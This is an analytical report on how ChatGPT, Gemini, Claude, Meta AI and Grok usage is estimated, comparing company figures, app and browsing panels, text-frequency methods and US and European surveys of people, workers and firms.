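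OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* explains that an automated system classified 100,000 consumer messages for each month from July 2024 to December 2025, or about one message in 800,000 at the mid-2025 rate. A random sample of this size can estimate worldwide shares to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the exclusions matter more than chance. OpenAI (2026) removes users who have opted out of letting the company train models on their data, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out business plans and Codex probably understates technical and business use.

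OpenAI also protects privacy by withholding results for small groups and adding small random changes to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy. Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual records, but the company could still publish separate counts of logged-in and logged-out users, or an estimate of how many accounts belong to the same people. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether duplicates have become more common as the service has grown.

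Some indirect evidence supports the totals. The internal figures The Information saw in July 2026 were close to those OpenAI announced days later, so the company was apparently not using a much lower number in private. The internal figures also showed that OpenAI was missing its own target. Sensor Tower, an outside firm, estimated that the ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

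OpenAI has a commercial interest in a large count, since it has cited the 1.2 billion to advertisers. Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements, so advertisers can reach only some of those users. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the figures, and no reliable public estimate of how many different people they represent. It also cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026 that Brockman had told employees to prioritize a measure of future revenue, which would make the number of active users less important inside the company.

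## How outsiders estimate use of ChatGPT and its rivals

To estimate how many people use ChatGPT without seeing OpenAI's records, some researchers record what a sample of people do on their phones or computers, and others look for signs of machine writing in published text. These methods also cover ChatGPT's rivals, whose owners publish either no figures or figures that are hard to compare with OpenAI's.

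### App panels

Estimates of ChatGPT's total use have to include the mobile app, because web traffic captures less of that use than it did before the app came out in 2023. Visits to the website grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while weekly users grew about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025.

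Sensor Tower gets its phone data from apps that it publishes. The firm's *Responsibly Sourced Data* describes a panel of people who agree to share data in exchange for using these apps, and algorithms that process information from millions of devices. The firm makes the same basic calculation as for a web panel, then has to correct for differences between its panel and the population.

Those differences could be large. Daring Fireball's *What’s the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023), a post on a technology blog, describes the apps that supply the panel's data. Several track screen time for people who want to use their phones less. Another is a free ad blocker that routes all of a phone's traffic through its own servers, and Sensor Tower said more than 15 million people had installed it. People who install such apps may adopt chatbots faster or more slowly than everyone else. If panel members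 are 20% more likely than the population to use ChatGPT, the uncorrected estimate will be 20% too high, however large the panel is.

Daring Fireball also objects that estimates of app use can't be checked against actual results, as political polls can be against elections. OpenAI's published count allows at least a partial check for ChatGPT. According to ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 810 million monthly users in November 2025. OpenAI's weekly count was approaching 900 million soon afterwards. A monthly count should include everyone in a weekly one, so the two figures cannot both be right if they cover the same users. Sensor Tower may have missed people who used only the website, or OpenAI's count may include many duplicates.

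Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) put the ChatGPT app alone at a billion monthly users by May 2026. App counts can also include duplicates. According to the documentation for *sensortowerR 2.0*, a program for retrieving Sensor Tower's data, the combined totals for different devices and platforms are not counts of distinct people.

The panel's coverage also varies by country. The totals for time spent on phones in Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* exclude Android phones in China and elsewhere that rely on app stores other than Google's. This has little effect on estimates for ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, but the same gap would lower estimates for Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

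### Gemini and Claude by the same method

An app panel is more useful for comparing assistants than for measuring any one of them, because some of its errors affect them all. Google said at its developer conference in May 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 900 million monthly users, up from 400 million a year earlier (Google, *I/O 2026*, 2026). The News in Data compared this with Sensor Tower's estimates for the same month, 662 million for Gemini and about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT. Google's figure for Gemini is 36% higher than Sensor Tower's.

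One possible reason Google's count of Gemini users is higher than Sensor Tower's estimate is that Sensor Tower's panel misses users. If it missed the same share of ChatGPT users, ChatGPT would have had about 1.5 billion monthly users in May. OpenAI has not published a monthly count that could test this. A spokesperson said only that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users "some time ago", according to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*. The other possibility is that Google counts activity that Sensor Tower does not. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Google has not explained how it defines a monthly active user.

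ChatGPT led Gemini in both users and time spent in May, and its lead was larger in time spent. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026* on Sensor Tower's blog, puts average use at about 215 minutes a month per ChatGPT user and 100 per Gemini user. Gemini had an estimated 60% as many users as ChatGPT in May and, if those averages applied that month, 28% as many minutes.

Sensor Tower is the source of two very different figures for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Reuters reported 56 million "global monthly active app users" for the second quarter of 2026 to date. A few days later, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* repeated the number without the word "app", which made it appear to cover all Claude users. The News in Data gives the other figure, about 245 million for May.

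The larger figure almost certainly includes the website. Sensor Tower's second measure, True Audience, estimates unique users across app and web. At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. Dividing the user counts of 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million by those shares gives nearly the same total each time, between 2.37 and 2.39 billion, so the counts and shares very likely come from the same measure. The growth rates also suggest two separate series. Reuters reports that Claude's app users grew by about 640% in a year, while Huang reports that its True Audience grew by 452%.

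If both estimates are right, roughly three-quarters of Claude's users in May never opened the app. That is plausible for an assistant that many people use on a computer at work, and Sensor Tower attributes Claude's growth to a strong web presence. The same comparison for ChatGPT suggests about one user in eleven relied on the website alone.

Similarweb's figures for the Claude app look higher than Sensor Tower's, but the two may be compatible. Similarweb estimated 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later, according to The News in Data. At a constant rate of growth, the app would have had about 60 million monthly users in April 2026 and 77 million in May, not far above Sensor Tower's 56 million. Anthropic publishes no user count that could confirm either firm's estimates.

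| Assistant | Company's latest figure by mid-2026 | Sensor Tower, app only | Sensor Tower, app and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 900 million a week (February 2026) | 1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 900 million a month (May 2026) | – | 662 million |
| Claude | none | 56 million | 245 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | – | – |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | – | – |

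### Assistants inside other products

Use of Meta AI and Grok is the hardest to check because many people come across them inside another product. A screen-time tracker can record that someone opened WhatsApp, but probably not whether they asked Meta AI a question or wrote to a friend. The company that owns the app can tell, but it also decides which taps and replies count as use.

Meta (2025) reported "almost 1 billion monthly actives" for Meta AI in its results for the first quarter of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg put the figure at a billion at the shareholder meeting in May, according to NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users within 20 months of launch, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users. Meta AI's separate app was about a month old, so nearly all of the billion must have used it through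 Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Those four apps had about 3.5 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta AI could reach a billion monthly users if fewer than three in ten of them used it once a month. Some may have done so by mistake. Engadget's *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users* notes that the assistant is very easy to start accidentally, and that Zuckerberg did not say how many people had sought it out. In an American poll, Epoch AI found far less use of Meta AI than of ChatGPT or Gemini. However, Meta's messaging apps are strongest outside the United States, so the poll cannot disprove the worldwide figure. Meta has not updated that figure since May 2025.

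A count can be much lower when people have to sign up, as they do for Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in August 2026. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created Muse accounts, according to Veiga. Muse was newer and this count covers only two countries, but it excludes accidental taps.

Google offers Gemini both on its own and within other products. It reports users of its AI features in Search separately, with more than a billion a month for AI Mode and 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Next Web says the figure for Gemini covers only people who open its app or website. Willison interprets Google's phrase "Gemini App" similarly, though he had been unsure whether using Gemini in Gmail or Google Docs counted.

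Even so, Google can bring people to the app through Android. It has been replacing Google Assistant, Android's older voice assistant, with Gemini, and planned to shut Assistant down on Android phones in September 2026. Someone who used Assistant to set kitchen timers may have become a Gemini user without choosing to. When Google announced a billion monthly users in August, it also said that more than 100 million people used Gemini on Apple's mobile devices, where it isn't the built-in assistant. Those users are better evidence of deliberate choice, but they are only about a tenth of the total.

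SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, reported in its stock-market filing that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has 117 million monthly users. According to The News in Data, SpaceX does not explain in the filing how it counts people who use Grok inside X, the social network. Social Media Today divides the 117 million by X's 550 million users and concludes that about 21% of X users use Grok, which assumes that every Grok user is also on X. Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, finds in *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* that Grok is mostly building an audience of its own. If so, the share of X users who use Grok is lower than 21%.

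Counting subscriptions avoids some of these problems. Fortune (2026) reports 1.9 million paying Grok users, or 1.6% of its 117 million users, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. A low share of subscribers would make sense if many of Grok's users only came across it while scrolling through X.

### Browsing on home computers

Household browsing records are narrower than app panels but include better information about who is in the sample. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Their data come from Comscore, an audience measurement firm that offers households free software or other rewards for installing a tracking program. The program records which websites they visit and for how long, but discards visits of under three seconds.

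Blank and colleagues count a household as an adopter if anyone has ever opened the ChatGPT website on the recorded computer.

By that definition, 9.3% of households had adopted ChatGPT by the last quarter of 2023 and 16.3% a year later. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time grew faster, from 0.14% to 0.40% over the same year.

| Households that had ever opened ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
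| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Younger head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Older head of household | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, but the evidence for it is mixed on income and clearer on age. The gap between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But high-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 1.5 times as likely in 2024, so poorer households were catching up in relative terms. The gap between young and old grew from 7.8 to 13.5 points, while the ratio stayed at a little over two.

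These rates are well below the true level of use. The data leave out phones and work computers, and surveys from the same period found higher rates for individual adults, even though household rates should be higher because a household with two adults has two chances to adopt. The sample also has too many middle-aged households. People aged 45 to 54 headed 39% of them, compared with 18% of American households with internet access. Blank and colleagues weight the results to match the census by age and income, but weights cannot correct for other differences between people who are willing to let a company record their browsing and people who are not.

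The study also estimates what ChatGPT does to the rest of a household's browsing. A simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and spend more time on job sites for the same reason. The researchers instead look at which websites each household visited in 2021. A household that spent much of its time on sites such as Wikipedia or Quizlet, where ChatGPT can do many of the same tasks, has a high "exposure" to it. If exposure affects later leisure browsing only by making people adopt ChatGPT, then

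effect of adoption = effect of exposure on leisure browsing / effect of exposure on adoption

A one-unit rise in the logarithm of exposure increased the logarithm of leisure browsing by 0.029 and the probability of adoption by 0.019. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.5, which means adoption multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient and freed up time for leisure.

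The size of that effect is hard to believe, because ChatGPT took up only about 2.5% of browsing time among the households that had tried it. Dividing by 0.019 also multiplies any error in the numerator by more than 50. For example, if families who used many school websites in 2021 later spent 1% more time on leisure sites because their children had left school, that alone would add about 0.5 to the result, a third of the total. The researchers control for age, income, region and the broad types of website a household visited, which makes such errors less likely. The adoption rates do not depend on this part of the analysis.

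Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* also includes a record of activity from December 2022 to December 2025, drawn from ChatGPT histories that 5,000 Americans shared. The histories cover every device on which a person was logged in, including phones. They can show how the habits of people who kept using ChatGPT changed. They can't show how many people quit, because Epoch AI recruited only people who used ChatGPT in 2026.

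### Traces in text

A different approach starts from what people write. LLMs use some words much more often than human writers do, so a rise in those words after ChatGPT's launch suggests that people are using LLMs to write. Researchers can use this to estimate how much of a large body of text comes from a machine without judging any single document. The basic model is a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

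Here α is the share of sentences written by an LLM. Suppose a word appears in 2% of sentences by people and 12% of sentences by an LLM, and researchers find it in 4% of the sentences in this year's press releases. Then α is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20%. In practice, researchers use many words at once and choose the α that makes the collection of sentences most probable. They take the human frequencies from documents written before ChatGPT came out and the machine frequencies from similar text that they ask an LLM to write.

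Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They analyzed about 687,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies, 537,000 corporate press releases, 304 million job adverts and 16,000 United Nations press releases, dating from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated that by late 2024, LLMs accounted for about 18% of the text in the complaints, up to 24% in the corporate press releases, nearly 14% in the UN press releases and just under 10% in job adverts from small firms.

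These figures are shares of text, not of people or documents. A figure of 24% could mean that about a quarter of companies have an LLM write everything, or that all of them use it for about a quarter of their sentences. The method also can't identify ChatGPT as the tool, because other LLMs use many of the same words unusually often.

Liang and colleagues also found that the shares rose quickly after ChatGPT's launch and then leveled off by 2024. OpenAI's count of weekly users doubled between November 2023 and August 2024, so the plateau does not mean that overall use had stopped growing. Perhaps most of the companies and consumers who wanted such help already had it. The researchers also suggest that newer models may write in ways that are harder to detect.

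Editing could have the same effect. In the example above, suppose people rewrite the machine's sentences until the telltale word appears in 7% of them instead of 12%. The word's overall frequency falls to 3%, and the estimate of α falls from 20% to 10%, even though the LLM drafted just as much. The method also misses people who use an LLM for ideas or research and then write the text themselves.

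Errors can also go the other way, because people may pick up words from the machine text they read. If human writers begin to use the word in 3% of their own sentences, its overall frequency rises to 4.8% and the estimate to 28%, with no change in how much the LLM wrote. The further researchers get from November 2022, the less certain they can be that their sample of human writing still represents how people write.

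More recent data come from authors' disclosures of LLM use. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 17% of biology preprints, papers posted before journal review, acknowledged using an LLM. Heavy editing does not hide these disclosures, which can also cover uses other than writing. But the figure is a share of papers rather than sentences, so it does not update the 2024 estimates, and it excludes authors who used an LLM without mentioning it.

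## What surveys say about how many people use generative AI

Surveys avoid the double counting in company figures and include the use at work that many device panels miss. But the results depend on who takes part and how they understand the question. In early 2026, American surveys put the share of people who use generative AI at 49% to 58%. By May, the share in one of them had reached 65%.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

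The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020, provides one of the most detailed data series on generative AI use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported the survey's first full results on generative AI, from more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024.

The respondents belong to a pool of about 15 million people who signed up with Qualtrics, a commercial survey company. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents earn 30% to 50% of the $5.50 that the researchers pay per completed survey, or roughly two dollars. Because people who volunteer for such a pool are not a random sample of the country, Qualtrics fills quotas for sex, age, race, education, income, region and other characteristics. It also drops anyone who finishes in less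 than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers.

The quotas never fill exactly. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7% of the 2024 respondents, but 15.0% of people in the survey's full age range in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey. Counting each of them as 15.0 / 11.7, or about 1.28 people, would correct the age balance but might upset the balance of education or income. The researchers therefore use raking, which adjusts for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them, including employment and occupation, match the CPS.

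As with the device panels, weighting can't correct the result if people who sign up are quicker to try new software than otherwise similar people. Lack of internet access is a smaller problem, since 96.8% of Americans in this age range live in a household with internet access.

The survey defined generative AI, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked whether respondents had heard of it. The 25.5% who said no skipped the remaining questions and counted as non-users. Employed people who said yes then answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, later, "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?" People without a job answered only "Do you use Generative AI?" The wording follows 1984 government questions about computers so that the researchers could compare the two technologies. The questions set no time limit, so respondents decided how recently they must have used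 generative AI to answer yes.

In late 2024, 39.6% of survey respondents used generative AI for any purpose. About 32% had used it in the previous week, and 9% had used it every day that week. Among employed respondents, 26.5% used it for work.

As a check, the researchers put the same questions to a different company's online panel in December 2024 and got 40.7%. The close match suggests that the result was not peculiar to Qualtrics' panel. However, the questions turned out to contain an error, which the second survey repeated because it used the same wording.

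### Why 39.6% became 45%

The later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for the same period. The researchers had not interviewed anyone new about 2024, but they had found that the question about awareness left some users uncounted.

In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group answered the questions in the original order. The other was asked about use first, and non-users could then choose "had not heard of it" as a reason. Measured awareness of generative AI was 79.6% in the first group and 88.4% in the second. Respondents earn about two dollars a survey, so they have a reason to keep it short. In their online appendix, Bick and colleagues suggest that some denied having heard of generative AI because they guessed that this would get them fewer questions.

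The effect on the adoption rate is easy to calculate, because the original survey in effect multiplied two shares:

adoption rate = share who have heard of generative AI × share of those who use it

The second share was similar in both groups. Changing the order therefore multiplies the adoption rate by 88.4 / 79.6, an increase of about 11%, from 39.6% to 44%. The researchers made the adjustment separately by age, sex, education and employment, and got 45%.

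This correction assumes that people hid their awareness as often in 2024 as in 2025. In support, the appendix gives an awareness rate of 79.4% for August 2024, almost the same as a year later. But the original paper gives 74.5% for August and November 2024 combined. Unless the two documents calculate the rate differently, awareness was less stable than the correction requires.

An earlier comparison was also a sign that the first estimate was too low. In February 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. The RPS found 29% in August and November. The researchers found the match reassuring, but ChatGPT had grown quickly since February, so the later survey should have found a clearly higher rate. The corrected RPS figure is 32%.

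The corrected series has risen every quarter since then. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report adoption rates of 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024, 54.5% a year later and 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026, which they surveyed in May. Quarterly gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February, a lower rate than the RPS found that month. SSRS's *Half of Americans Using AI Chat on Weekly Basis* (2026) put weekly use of AI platforms at 52%, based on a survey by Edison Research, which the polling company SSRS owns. By May, that figure had risen to 65%, according to Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026). Between the two Edison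 surveys, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50%, based on a poll for the research group Epoch AI.

| Survey | Date in 2026 | Ages | Respondents | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | February | 18–64 | about 5,000 | uses generative AI | 58% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 18+ | 5,119 | ever uses an AI chatbot | 49% |
| Edison | 5–9 February | 18+ | 991 | used an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
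| Epoch AI/Ipsos | 3–6 March | 18+ | 2,021 | used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| RPS | May | 18–64 | about 5,000 | uses generative AI | 62% |
| Edison | 14–18 May | 18+ | 1,030 | used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |

Age explains nearly all of the gap between Pew and the RPS, which leaves out people aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey, only 23% of that group used chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30. People aged 65 and over are roughly 23% of American adults, so removing them from Pew's total of 49% gives (49 − 0.23 × 23) / 0.77, or about 57% of people aged 18 to 64. The RPS figure is 58%. This agreement is also good evidence for the RPS, because Pew recruits its panel in a very different way.

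Pew, Edison and Ipsos all use panels recruited by post from lists of home addresses, so people can't volunteer. Pew and Edison also interview some people by telephone. But few of the people invited end up taking part. Of those Pew invited, 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those were still active in February, and 87% of those selected for the survey took part, for an overall response rate of 3%. Pew's weights include how often people use the internet, which should help if heavy internet users are more likely to respond.

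Differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain why Edison's figures are higher than Pew's. SSRS interviewed people for both, and its *AI User Metrics* describes recruiting people by address in much the same way.

The wording probably matters more. Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" This question should give a higher rate than one about the past week, yet Pew's 49% is slightly below the two weekly figures from around the same time. In Pew's survey, 34% of adults used chatbots at least several times a week and another 15% used them less often. Even if two-thirds of that 15% had used one in a given week, the weekly rate would be only 44%.

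Ipsos (2026) instead showed people a list and asked, "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" A list can remind people of a service they had forgotten, or one they don't think of as a chatbot. Gemini is the most likely example, because Google also builds it into other products. About a quarter of adults told Edison in February that they had used Gemini in the past week, the same share that told Pew they *ever* use it. The ChatGPT figures make more sense, since 44% told Pew they ever use it and 36% told Edison they had used it in the past week. Some of Edison's respondents may have been thinking of Google's search summaries, which 60% of adults told Pew they read.

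A still broader question produces a higher rate. NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked about using "AI for personal activities in your everyday life", without limiting it to chatbots. In November 2025, 38% said they never did, so up to 62% did. That is 13 points above Pew's figure from three months later.

Product lists also have a weakness, because careless respondents may tick boxes at random. Epoch AI (2026) explains that its October survey with Ipsos included a fictitious service, and that Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to have used it. Random ticking distorts the results most for small products. If one respondent in a hundred ticked every box, a service with 1% real use would appear to have about twice as many users as it does.

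### Sampling error and Edison's jump

Chance can also make surveys disagree. Pollsters usually report a margin of error that would contain the true figure in 95 of 100 repeated samples, if nothing but chance affected the result:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The design effect, d, accounts for the precision lost when some respondents are weighted more heavily than others. PPC Land (2026) gives a design effect of 1.4 for Edison's May survey, so its 1,030 respondents provided about as much precision as 736 people drawn at random.

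For the 65% in May, the margin is 1.96 × √(1.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,030), or 3.4 percentage points. With the same design effect, the margin for February's 52% is 3.7 points. (Edison's published margin of 3.6 points for May assumes a share of 50%, where the formula gives its largest value.) The margin for the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3.4² + 3.7²) ≈ 5.0

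So weekly use rose by 13 points, give or take five, which is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Pew's 49% and Edison's 52% in February differ by three points. Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points, so the margin for the difference is about four points, and chance could explain the difference. Chance could not easily explain the larger gap between Edison's weekly rate and the weekly rate implied by Pew respondents' answers about how often they use AI.

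Edison also added Meta AI to its list on 10 March, between the two surveys, so anyone who used only Meta AI counted as a user in May but not in February. In May, 14% of adults said they had used Meta AI in the past week. If a quarter of them used nothing else on the list, the addition would account for 3.5 points of the 13-point rise. It could explain the whole rise only if nearly all Meta AI users used no other assistant. Use of ChatGPT also rose by 7 points and use of Gemini by 13.

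The RPS rose by only 3.9 points over the same three months. It measures whether people use generative AI at all, so it would miss existing users who began to use it every week. But there were too few such users to explain Edison's result. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, an online monitor that tracks several surveys, nearly 90% of users already use generative AI weekly. Applied to the RPS for May, that share implies that about 55% of adults under 65 were weekly users, while Edison found 51% even among people aged 55 and over. Use very probably grew that spring, but Edison's series alone, with its changed list, is weak evidence for a gain of 36 million weekly users.

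Another survey series shows no growth in frequent use among people familiar with AI tools. In Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America*, just under 60% of them used the tools often or sometimes, about the same as in November 2025. The number of frequent users could still have risen, because Ipsos asked only people familiar with the tools, and that group may have grown. For example, if it grew from 70% to 80% of adults and 60% of it still used AI frequently, frequent users would rise from 42% to 48% of adults.

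A survey's margin of error does not cover errors caused by how questions are asked, which can be much larger. The RPS had nearly 10,000 respondents in 2024, which would have given it a margin of about one percentage point if it had drawn them at random, but moving one question changed its result by more than five points.

Survey results also differ on daily use. About a quarter of adults, or half of all chatbot users, told Pew that they used chatbots at least once a day. In Stanford's monitor, only a quarter of generative AI users use it daily. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, whereas the RPS asks about the previous week. Someone who uses ChatGPT on most days might tell Pew "about once a day" but would not count as a daily user in the RPS if they had skipped a day that week.

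Only 20% of adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they were at least somewhat likely to use one within a year. If all of them did, and no current user stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 59%. Among non-users, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason they don't use chatbots, while 29% said the same of not knowing how. People's forecasts of their own use are unreliable when a product changes quickly, but the survey answers suggest that teaching people how to use chatbots would bring in fewer users than giving them a reason to want one.

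### Workers, firms and executives

Estimates of use at work differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares surveys from late 2025 whose results range from 18% to 78%, mostly because the surveys count different things.

Suppose a town has ten firms. One employs 110 people and the other nine employ ten each, so there are 200 workers in total. Only the large firm has adopted AI, and 60 of its employees use it. A survey that counts firms finds an adoption rate of 10%. A survey that weights each firm by its number of employees finds 55%, because 110 of the 200 workers are at a firm that uses AI. A survey of workers finds 30%. If ten people at the small firms also use ChatGPT without telling their employers, the rate among workers rises to 35% and the other two rates stay the same.

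About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

| Survey | Who answers | What the share means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | businesses | firms that use AI | 18% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | executives | workers at firms that use AI | 78% |
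| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | executives | workers at firms that use LLMs | 54% |
| RPS, November 2025 | workers | workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | employees | employees who use AI in their work | 50% |
| Pew, February 2026 | workers | workers who use chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |

The executives' figure is best read as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer. Executives may also overstate its use, because they are under pressure to show they are adopting it. The Census survey may understate use, because some of the people who fill it in don't know what their colleagues do. About one in ten answered "do not know".

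The Census Bureau's rate also depends heavily on wording. Until late 2025, its survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A law firm that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could reasonably say no. In November 2025, the bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Comparing figures from before and after the change would therefore suggest a surge that did not happen. Growth under the new wording has been slow, with rates between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (2026).

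The St. Louis Fed concludes that the apparent gap between workers and firms resulted mostly from the narrow question. The figures only partly support this. The new wording raised the rate for firms by about seven points, but it is still less than half the rate for workers. Allen's explanation, that most firms are small but most workers are not at small firms, accounts for more of the remaining gap.

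The three surveys of workers are easier to reconcile, because those with broader definitions found higher rates. According to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 employees about "artificial intelligence", which can include software unrelated to chatbots. The RPS asks about generative AI and found 43% in early 2026, while Pew asked only about chatbots. The Gallup and RPS results are closer for daily use. Gallup found 13% of employees used AI daily, and the RPS found 12% of workers did a few months earlier. Most of the difference is therefore among occasional users, who may not be sure whether their use counts.

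Edison's figure for AI use at work is higher than those from the three surveys of workers once people without jobs are excluded. In May, 33% of all adults, a group that includes retired people and others without a job, had used an AI platform for business in the past week. In Pew's survey, 59% of adults worked for pay. If only working people use AI for business, Edison's figure is equivalent to about 56% of workers.

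Stanford's monitor reports that the share of workers who use generative AI fell in surveys by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, while it kept rising towards 50% in Gallup's surveys and the RPS. Gallup's figure rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in early 2026, and the RPS rate for work rose by almost ten points in the year to November 2025. Increases that large in two independent series make a general retreat from AI at work unlikely. The Hartley surveys and the RPS found similar rates of daily use among users. Allen reports that the rate was a third in the Hartley surveys in December 2025, compared with about three in ten in the RPS a month earlier.

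Even when many people use AI at work, few may also use it for any particular part of their job. Since August 2025, the RPS has shown each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they do and which they use generative AI for. Bick and colleagues found that at least 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did so in only one in six. No task had an adoption rate above 70%. People who do nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

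### Other countries

Comparisons between countries are most reliable when they come from a single survey that uses the same question in each. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) extends the RPS to six European countries. In January and February 2026, 43.0% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in the United Kingdom and 25.6% in Italy, the lowest rate of the seven. The six European countries averaged 32%.

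The American lead is larger in how much workers use AI. American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using it, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute an important part of the differences in adoption to the kinds of workers and firms each country has. Adoption is also higher where firms encourage their staff to use AI.

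Official statistics on firms appear to contradict this, because they show a higher rate in Europe. In 2025, about 157,000 firms in 32 European countries answered a survey coordinated by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. On average, 20% used AI, slightly more than the American rate of 17% to 18% at the time. The rate was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and below 10% in countries including Poland, Greece and Romania.

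Again, the questions differ. The European survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. It also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, although the St. Louis Fed finds that this makes little difference to the American rate. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed used that pattern to estimate that 34% of American firms would have reported using AI in early 2025 if asked a question like the European one. When the Census Bureau later broadened its wording, the rate was only half that. Either the single American question still misses many kinds of AI, or the European pattern does not apply to the United States.

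Executives in seven countries answered a more recent survey between May and July 2026. Stanford's monitor, updated in November, reports the highest use in the United States and the lowest in Mexico and South Africa. In most of the countries, firms expected their use of generative AI to fall over the next three years. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the rising use among American workers, and the executives who made it may not know which tools their staff will choose.

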